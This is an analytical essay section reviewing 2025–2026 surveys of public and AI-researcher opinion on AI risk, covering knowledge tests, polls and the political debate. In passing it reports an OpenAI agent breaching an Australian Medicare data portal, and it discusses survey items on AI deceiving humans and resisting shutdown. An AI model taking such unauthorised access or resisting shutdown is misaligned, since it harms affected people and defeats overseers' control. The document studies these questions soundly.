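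We learn even less from questions about vocabulary. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what the letters LLM stand for, 34% knew it was "large language model" and 48% said they weren't sure. Even among daily users of AI, only 41% knew. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom YouGov interviewed about the results, pointed out that people don't need to know the abbreviation to use a language model or understand its purpose. The result is still useful to anyone who explains AI risk to the public, since most of the audience won't understand a speaker who says "LLM" without explaining it.

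### Do people who know more worry more?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults in October 2025. It included a test of what AI can already do and questions about future AI, so it is one of the few surveys that connect people's knowledge of AI with their concern about it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the detailed results.

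Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, listed abilities and asked whether AI already had each one, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. For example, AI could already recommend films and translate correctly, but could not feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. The firm then sorted people into three groups by their scores out of 16. In this survey, "expert-level AI" means autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" means systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work.

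| | High score (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Call possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Call AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Think it very likely that advanced AI without proper safeguards will cause significant harm to humanity | 67% | 52% | 30% |
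| Call curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Call ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI | 55% | 60% | 55% |

In the table, people who know more about AI are much more worried about it. There are several reasons to think the true connection is weaker.

First, the test includes questions about danger. It asks whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can take action to avoid being shut down. Bryson Gillette counted "already can" as the right answer to both. Just under half of respondents got the first right, and fewer got the second. People who already fear AI are likely to choose "already can" for both, whether or not they know of any evidence, and this can change their group. Someone with ten other right answers is in the moderate group without these two and in the high group with them. But these two questions can't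 account for all of the difference between the low and high groups. Low scorers had at most 7 right answers and high scorers had at least 12, so the groups differ by at least three right answers on other subjects.

The wording of the answers may also have confused people. Respondents rated each risk on a scale from a "very good" to a "very bad" reason *not* to develop the technology. Twenty-three per cent called human extinction a bad reason. A few may have meant that, but I suspect others meant that extinction would be bad.

 

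If low scorers misread the scale more often, they would look less worried than they are. They were also less likely to call curing diseases a good reason to develop AI, which suggests that some of them answered carelessly or didn't follow the questions. The question about significant harm asked for a likelihood from 0 to 100, which avoids the double negative, and the gap there is just as wide. But careless answers would reduce that figure too.

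Everyone read short descriptions of the two kinds of AI before answering the questions about risk. The description of superhuman AI mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, and said that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Reading this probably raised overall concern, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Americans think without a briefing. It is less likely to explain the difference between high and low scorers, since both groups read the same text, unless the high scorers read it more carefully.

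High scorers also differ from low scorers in other ways. Forty-seven per cent of them are 55 or older and 53% went to college, while 78% of low scorers did not. High scorers also think about the long-term effects of AI more often. The published comparisons do not adjust for these differences. High scorers may also have been worried about AI before they learned about it.

The sponsor's position is also a reason for caution. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the results a "clear mandate" for policymakers to advance cautiously. The institute, which shares that aim, chose which risks to ask about and how to describe the technology. To its credit, it published the breakdowns that make these criticisms possible and called for more studies by independent researchers.

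Even allowing for these problems, knowledge and concern are probably still connected. The people who scored lowest were the least worried, which counts against the idea that people fear AI because they know little about it. The results are much weaker evidence that learning about AI makes people worry. An easy improvement would be to leave out the questions about deception and shutdown, recalculate the scores, and compare people of the same age and education.

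Bryson Gillette found that respondents who claimed advanced or expert knowledge of AI, used it often or worked in technology tended to answer more like the low scorers than the high scorers. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. In the same group, 36% expected technical limits or governments to prevent superhuman AI, compared with 31% of low scorers and 15% of high scorers.

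The simplest explanation is that many of these people overrate themselves. But some may know a lot about building software, which a test of AI's abilities doesn't measure, and those who work in the industry have a financial reason to oppose restrictions. Others may have clicked through the survey without reading it, which would produce low scores and occasional claims to be an expert. These results are therefore weak evidence about the views of actual AI researchers.

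### Right answers that stop being right

The answer key for a test about what AI can do goes out of date. In September 2025 it was fairly safe to say that AI could not run a successful company. By late 2026 AI agents can do far more of a company's work, and the answer depends on how much human help is allowed and what counts as success. A respondent who has followed the news closely might now answer "already can" and score lower on the old key than someone who hasn't thought about AI for a year.

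Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, have published the key to an 18-question true-or-false test. They used it in a study that followed people's use and opinions of AI over time, which they describe in the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*. Several of its answers show how hard it is to write a key that lasts:

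- "The language understanding of AI systems does not yet reach that of humans" counts as true. The word "yet" practically invites the answer to change. The key also counts it as false that humans are better than language models at answering questions about a text, so the first answer is right only if understanding means something more than answering well.
- It counts as true that a chatbot can probably answer the question "Will it rain tomorrow?" correctly. This holds for a chatbot that can check a forecast, but not for one that has only its training data.
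- It counts as false that the law requires labels on AI-generated content. A new law could reverse that overnight, and the answer may already differ between countries.

Some answers are disputed rather than outdated. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien key marks as false the claim that language models can "intentionally lie and spread false information", while Bryson Gillette's key counts deceiving humans as something AI can already do. The two are compatible if deception doesn't require intention, but few respondents will consider that distinction during a survey. A person who believes that AI can deceive people on purpose would gain a point in the American survey and lose one in the German test. Deception is one of the things that supporters of the AI risk argument fear, so each key partly rewards one side of the debate.

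An outdated answer key can also create false trends. If researchers repeat a test every year with the same key, people who keep up with AI will appear to be forgetting things, while updating the key will lower the scores of people whose beliefs haven't changed. Researchers could avoid the problem by testing only facts that don't change, such as that language models learn from large amounts of text, but the AI risk argument depends heavily on what AI can do and how fast it is improving, and those facts change most quickly. Researchers who want to test them will have to date their answer keys and check each one before using it again.

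The choice of questions also affects which groups seem well informed. In YouGov's survey, Generation Z was the most likely to know what the letters LLM stand for (60%, compared with 18% of baby boomers). But Bryson Gillette's high scorers were disproportionately over 55, so neither result shows that one generation understands AI better overall.

### What people think they know

Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't need an answer key, so they are much more common than tests. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48% of American adults say they have heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. Only 18% are extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, though about half don't use them at all. About three in ten named chatbots as the technology that first came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including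 *The Terminator*. None of these questions measures what people know, because someone can hear about AI every day and still think it works from a script.

Canadians seem to underrate their AI skills. In a survey by the bank TD and the polling company Ipsos, only 3% gave themselves an A, 40% a C and 21% an F, yet 72% passed a knowledge test (TD, 2025). The self-ratings had barely changed by February 2026, when 4% gave themselves an A and 75% a C or lower (TD, 2026).

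People in the Netherlands seem to overrate their AI proficiency. More than two-thirds of respondents to Conclusion's survey said they had at least a basic level, but the average score was only 5.1 out of 10.

This difference probably comes more from the tests than from the people who took them. The Canadian test was about uses of AI, and Ipsos (2025) gives the example of whether AI translates languages in real time. Many people could answer that from experience or common sense. The Dutch test included technical terms that most people have never needed. The same people would look modest on an easy test and overconfident on a hard one, so a claim that the public overestimates its knowledge of AI means little unless readers can see the questions.

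True-or-false tests are also easy to pass by luck. TD gave Americans a similar quiz with ten statements, and the *AI Insights Report* counts six right answers as a pass. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would pass 38% of the time. Among people who gave themselves an A, 18% failed the quiz, compared with between 26% and 35% in every generation. Their self-ratings were therefore somewhat informative, although the report stresses the 18% figure and calls it a disconnect between perceived and actual knowledge.

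A stricter comparison has the same people rate themselves and take a test on the same subjects. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, did this with 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan, who rated themselves on 15 statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and answered 25 multiple-choice questions about classroom situations. One question asked which task called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new designs for game characters.

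The correlation between the self-ratings and the test scores was low. Zhang and colleagues identified six types of teacher, including some who overestimated themselves, some who underestimated themselves and some who were about right. Because the errors go in both directions, researchers can't correct the self-ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. The study is limited because the teachers were volunteers. Some of the statements, such as being careful about the misuse of AI, also concern attitudes more than knowledge, which by itself would lower the correlation.

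How researchers recruit respondents can distort both kinds of measure. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults through an online platform that pays research participants. The sample matched the population in age, sex and region, but 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good, and 93% had used a language model. They cite an Ipsos survey for the BBC that found only 58% of British people had used one. Online tests of AI knowledge may likewise miss many of the people who know least.

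What a pollster reports about the views of "informed" people on AI depends on how the pollster defines "informed." In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people with high test scores were unusually worried about advanced AI, while people who called themselves experts were unusually willing to let companies build it. A headline writer could describe either group as the Americans who know the most about AI.

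The Tübingen researchers ask people to rate their knowledge from 1 to 5, predict what percentage of the questions they will get right, and then say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The certainty ratings distinguish someone who guesses that chatbots lie on purpose from someone who is certain of it, which their scores alone would not do. A speaker explaining the AI risk argument would need to give the first person information and the second a reason to change their mind.

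## Opinion polls and political debate in 2026

Opinion polls record people's fears regardless of how much they know about the subject. In September 2026, several American pollsters asked whether AI might destroy humanity, while AI company leaders were warning about it in the news. Most respondents said they were worried, but that answer can mean several things.

### What people told pollsters

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September. In it, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

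At least 40% of Americans must therefore be concerned about human survival without naming autonomous agents as the bigger worry. Someone may fear for human survival because a terrorist could use AI to design a virus, not because an AI system might pursue goals nobody intended. So the 73% figure doesn't measure how many Americans accept the AI risk argument, although some people surely accept it and still think human misuse is more urgent.

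*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from the same month. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain", and 22% saw very little risk or none. The word "terrified" in the title is much stronger than these answers support. A moderate chance might mean 5% to one person and 50% to another, and someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity while thinking that it probably won't. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

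The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. Slightly less than half thought the same about competing with China.

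Americans were already pessimistic about AI before the September news. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and roughly seven in ten expected it to make their personal information less secure. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March. In that survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, and 17% expected a positive one.

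### What an answer can mean

People can give a pollster the same answer about AI risk for different reasons. A woman who says she is "somewhat concerned" about AI and human survival may have thought about AI agents, their goals and why switching them off might fail. She may have just heard on the radio that the head of an AI company wants to slow down. Or she may never have considered the matter, and say this because "not concerned at all" sounds reckless in reply to a question about human survival.

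If people have thought a belief through, they should still hold it months later. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some evidence of this, because 1,241 people answered the same questions in the spring and again in June or July. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. For how often they had used AI in the past month, it was 0.66. People's opinions were about as steady as their reports of their own behaviour, so it seems unlikely that they were making up answers on the spot. But both rounds ended before September, and neither included a question about extinction. People can also hold a lasting opinion about something they know very little about.

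In September, 53% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University Poll thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollster describes as little changed since March. That stability suggests people were not mainly reacting to headlines, though a question about daily life may be a poor guide to fears of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read about how much AI improved in those three years, so the news alone doesn't explain why only liberals became more worried. The two groups may follow different news outlets, or may have begun to treat AI as a partisan issue.

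The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about "a technology" causing it, 41% were. Because AI is a technology, anyone concerned about the first should also be concerned about the second, so the later figure should have been higher, particularly since YouGov found that concern about AI and extinction rose during 2025. The most likely explanation is that "AI" reminds people of a particular story, perhaps from a film, and "a technology" does not. People whose answers depend on such a reminder probably did not reach them by working through the argument's steps.

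### More answers to choose from

The answers pollsters offer also affect the results. In April, Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and nearly everyone picked one. AP-NORC also let people choose both parties or neither. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, included "not sure" as an answer about President Donald Trump's AI policy.

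| Subject | Fewer answers to choose from | More answers to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Which party is better on AI | Fox News: Democrats 51%, Republicans 46% | AP-NORC: Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39%, both equally nearly 20% |
| Trump's handling of AI | AP-NORC: approve 31%, disapprove 67% | *Trump and AI*: approve 19%, disapprove 52%, not sure 29% |
| What AI companies should do | Politico: pause development 48% | Quinnipiac: stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
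| Pace of AI development | AP-NORC: too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% | Pew: too fast about two-thirds, about right and not sure roughly a fifth each, too slow 2% |

The polls in each row also differ in date or in whom they sampled, so the answer options explain only part of each gap. Still, the first three rows suggest that many people have no firm view about which politician or remedy to support. A newspaper could truthfully report either that nearly half of Americans want to pause AI or that fewer than a third want to stop it. The view that AI is moving too fast looks much firmer, because about as many people held it when they could easily have said they weren't sure.

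Poll results also depend on whether people rate several worries separately or have to choose between them. AP-NORC's respondents rated human control and jobs separately, and were about equally worried about each. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters to choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy.

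Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option is too easy to agree with, since few people will say they are against being careful. Quinnipiac's finding that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" is stronger evidence, because the question includes a drawback. A harder test would name something people want that a slowdown could delay, such as new medicines. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, far more than expected it to help in any other area.

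### What people bring up themselves

Fear of extinction is less prominent when poll questions don't mention it. For Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions about AI aloud in March and April. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few said that even the people who build AI don't seem to feel in control of it, which is close to the AI risk argument.

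In September 2025 Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that when Pew asked people to describe the main risks of AI in their own words, they wrote most about the erosion of human abilities, such as children's curiosity and creativity, and about loss of control. A notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam couldn't remember a feature film about a sinister smartphone, and she thinks films have prepared people to fear AI in a way that never happened with earlier technology.

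Films such as *The Terminator* make loss of control easy to imagine, so speakers don't have to introduce the idea from scratch. Unfortunately, viewers also learn the wrong explanation from them. The machines in *The Terminator* hate people, or at least hunt them, but the AI risk argument doesn't depend on hostility. A listener who thinks the danger is a machine turning evil will be reassured by polite chatbots.

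AI ranks lower still when people consider all of the country's problems. In Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* (February 2026), 29% named the government or political leadership as the most important problem and 20% named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation. On midterm election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

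The 73% may still have been sincere. A voter can fear nuclear war and still vote on grocery prices, which affect them every week. A vote is also a poor way to express concern about AI if the candidates seem equally bad on it, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither party. But as long as voters rank extinction so low, politicians have little reason to fear losing an election over it.

The data centres that power AI did become a prominent issue in major races, according to Ortutay and Sanders. These centres use large amounts of electricity, and people can see them from the road. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

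### The arguments of autumn 2026

The political argument intensified in the second week of September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling on the top American companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the idea, as Landymore recounts.

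Around the same time, the public learned more about AI agents that had misbehaved. OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

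On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also opposed a slowdown because China would gain an advantage. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But his policy had changed less than his tone, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

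Trump's change of tone brought him somewhat closer to public opinion. In mid-September, 76% of likely voters put safety ahead of innovation in AI and 12% put innovation first, according to *Trump and AI*. Among Republicans the split was 73% to 18%. Polls may have changed his mind, but the incidents and the industry's own warnings could also have done so.

Little of this was about the steps of the AI risk argument, such as whether training gives agents the wrong goals or whether a more competent system would gain power over people. The researcher accused a company of recklessness, and the word "hoax" implies that the people giving the warning are dishonest. Trump's condition for guardrails was about China, and someone could accept every step of the argument and still agree with him that a slowdown by one side would only give the other the lead. Amodei's essay may well have explained the danger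 in detail, but Landymore's article mentions only what Amodei asked for and who agreed.

The cases of misbehaving agents were the most relevant to the argument itself. When an agent breaks into a health portal without anyone wanting it to, people have a concrete reason to doubt that developers can reliably set an AI system's goals, even if they don't know the word "alignment". But one breach isn't evidence that a system would seek lasting power, so it supports the second step of the argument much better than the third.

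The people Ortutay and Sanders interviewed talked mainly about jobs and trust. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, could picture driverless lorries running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher from Utah, complained that the government lets the companies do whatever they want, and did not accept Chinese competition as a good enough reason. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from New Mexico, expected AI to keep progressing and said that the speed "doesn't really bother me".

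None of the three people quoted in the article explained why an AI system might want something its makers didn't intend. They may have said more than the reporter quoted, and three people are too few to represent the public. But their worries resemble those in Slingshot's much larger set of spoken answers, where the comments about jobs were among the most personal. More people also expect job losses than any other consequence of AI. In 2026, 79% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier (Gallup, 2026).

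### Trust in place of technical knowledge

Most people cannot check warnings about AI, so they decide whether to believe them by judging the people who give them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only 26% of respondents in Politico's poll thought those leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt.

These answers are more compatible than they seem. If a cigarette manufacturer says that smoking kills, even people who distrust the company have reason to believe it, because the admission could reduce its sales. The same people may distrust AI leaders because those leaders keep building something they call dangerous. But an AI company risks less with its warning than the cigarette manufacturer does, because the warning also suggests that the product is extraordinarily powerful, so people who suspect marketing have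 a point.

One view is that people can manage quite well without technical knowledge. A homeowner who can't judge electrical wiring can still insist that someone other than the electrician inspect it. Support for independent AI safety standards follows the same reasoning and requires no knowledge of neural networks. Most of Slingshot's respondents knew too little to tell AI companies apart, but those with opinions pointed to things they could judge, such as how a company handled private data. Several praised Anthropic for refusing to help the government with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A 75-year-old woman from New Jersey made a reasonable argument about incentives when she said that companies would take shortcuts on safety because "profit is their bottom line".

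The opposing view is that concern without understanding is unstable and easy to redirect, because people who rely on trust will follow whoever they trust. There is good evidence for this as well. In 2024, under President Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, 61% did. Among Democrats the figure rose by 20 points to 74%, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Both groups were probably responding to the change of president rather than to anything they had learned about AI regulation. Slingshot's respondents likewise judged Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, mostly by what they already thought of Musk.

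The choice of example can also change opinions. Slingshot's respondents leaned against using AI in war when the question was general, but more supported than opposed a specific use, AI processing targeting data in Iran. This was partly a sensible response to new detail, because many of them distinguished between a tool that analyses information and a machine that makes the decision. But it also shows how much a campaigner could gain by choosing the example.

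Party loyalty doesn't fully determine opinion on AI. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though still 65 percentage points, compared with about 75 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Both parties' voters also mostly agree on human control. They differ more on how serious the danger is. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

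The polls suggest that Americans' general unease about AI is fairly stable, while their views about whom to blame and what to do are much easier to change. This matters for people who want the public to act on the AI risk argument, because a politician could satisfy many worried voters by protecting jobs and blocking a local data centre, neither of which would make it easier to give an AI system the right goals. Voters who knew the argument's steps would be better able to notice this.

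Trump's change of tone offers a partial test of how far people follow leaders they trust. Liberals and conservatives have heard about the same misbehaving AI agents, so if YouGov repeats its question and concern about extinction rises from 44% among conservatives but stays level among liberals, the president's words will be a more likely cause than the agents' behaviour.

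## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers should be better placed than most people to judge the AI risk argument, and both sides of the debate can accurately cite surveys of them. Supporters can point out that the median researcher sees about a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, while sceptics can point out that only 3% of researchers name existential risk as their biggest worry. The figures come from different questions, neither of which tests whether the researchers know the argument.

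### Do researchers know the terms?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with eight technical terms. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

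Four of the terms came from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. For each, respondents chose from "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". These are the results for the safety terms, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
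|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (different goals lead agents to seek the same means) | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

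In Field's survey, 21% of AI experts said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence fairly well or well, and another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is probably higher, because the remaining 63% include everyone who chose "heard of it", whom Field doesn't count separately. Field wrongly states in the abstract and discussion that only 21% had heard of the idea, and people often repeat the mistake.

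Even the correct figures are easy to over-interpret, because respondents rated their own knowledge, and self-ratings of AI knowledge are a poor guide to test scores. Field also asked about familiarity with terms, and people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Empirical risk minimisation, one of the four machine-learning terms, means choosing the model that has the smallest average error on the training examples. Most people who train a neural network do something very like this, yet 43% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Similarly, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although 63% didn't know that term.

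The survey shows that most AI researchers outside the safety field don't know its vocabulary, so a speaker may need to explain "instrumental convergence" to machine-learning professors as much as to anyone else. The survey is weaker evidence that these researchers have never encountered the ideas.

### Tools and agents

Field also asked for agreement with nine statements, most of them common objections taken from earlier interviews with AI researchers. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a stricter definition than many.

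| Statement, shortened | Share of all who agree | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
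| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them, probably seven, since every average in their column is a multiple of 1/7 (1.29, for instance, is 9/7 rounded).

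Field identifies two worldviews from the correlations between answers. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect AI systems to have drives towards self-preservation and think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn AIs off, while those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8.

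This fits the structure of the AI risk argument quite well. The argument's first step is that people will build AI systems with their own goals. Someone who rejects that step has no reason to worry about the off-switch problem, because a tool without its own goals has no reason to resist being switched off.

Field's correlations show that certain beliefs tend to go together, not that people fall into two camps. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said these risks are overstated, at least 20% must have said both. Holding both views is sensible, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a nuclear accident and still want nuclear engineers to worry about one.

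### Does unfamiliarity cause the doubt?

Field suggests that scepticism among AI experts may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. This explanation applies the deficit model of public understanding to researchers.

The main evidence is that people who knew the terms were more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concludes that familiarity and concern are strongly linked, but a correlation of that size is modest. Squaring it shows that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

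Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But the 15% is about 4 people out of 26, and the group probably included the seven safety researchers. None of the seven can have agreed with the statement, because their average answer was 1.29 and a single "agree" would have made it higher. If all seven were in the group, removing them leaves 4 out of 19, or 21%. That is still about half of 41%, but with only 19 people the gap could well be due to chance.

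Even a much stronger correlation wouldn't show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read about it. Field's recruitment adds to this problem, because most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship, Cambridge ERA:AI, which also funded the survey. People who join a safety fellowship are usually worried about AI before they learn the vocabulary there.

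Field did include a small experiment, which in principle gets around this. Respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again:

- a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a famous warning that deals mainly with other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future
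- a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that doesn't mention AGI or extinction, for comparison

After the readings, people were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field takes the lack of movement as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, but the small sample could equally explain it. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and only Russell's was mainly about alignment. The result is weak evidence against the idea that a short explanation persuades sceptical experts, and almost no evidence about the effect of a longer one.

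The written comments show more about why people weren't persuaded. One respondent complained that the reading extrapolated "naively from a graph", and pointed out that Moore's law, extended far enough, would give transistors smaller than any physically meaningful length. This person plainly understands exponential growth but doubts that it will last. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

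Field also asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk. One named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another the belief that AIs can simply be turned off. A third named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate people "like many movies". A supporter of the AI risk argument would agree that this last idea is a misconception, since the argument doesn't require AI to be conscious or malicious. It's therefore hard to know whether the third respondent rejects the argument or has only encountered the version in films.

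### Where the 5% comes from

Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part, many for a $50 payment. She describes the methods and answers her critics in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question: a general one, one limited to the next hundred years, and one limited to catastrophes that happen because humans can't control advanced AI. The median was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other. A median of 5% means that half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Answers varied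 enormously, so the median doesn't show that AI researchers agree on 5%.

Headlines in January 2024 reported this as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Some researchers objected to the survey itself, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. Some of them told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist organisations that campaign on existential risk.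 Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

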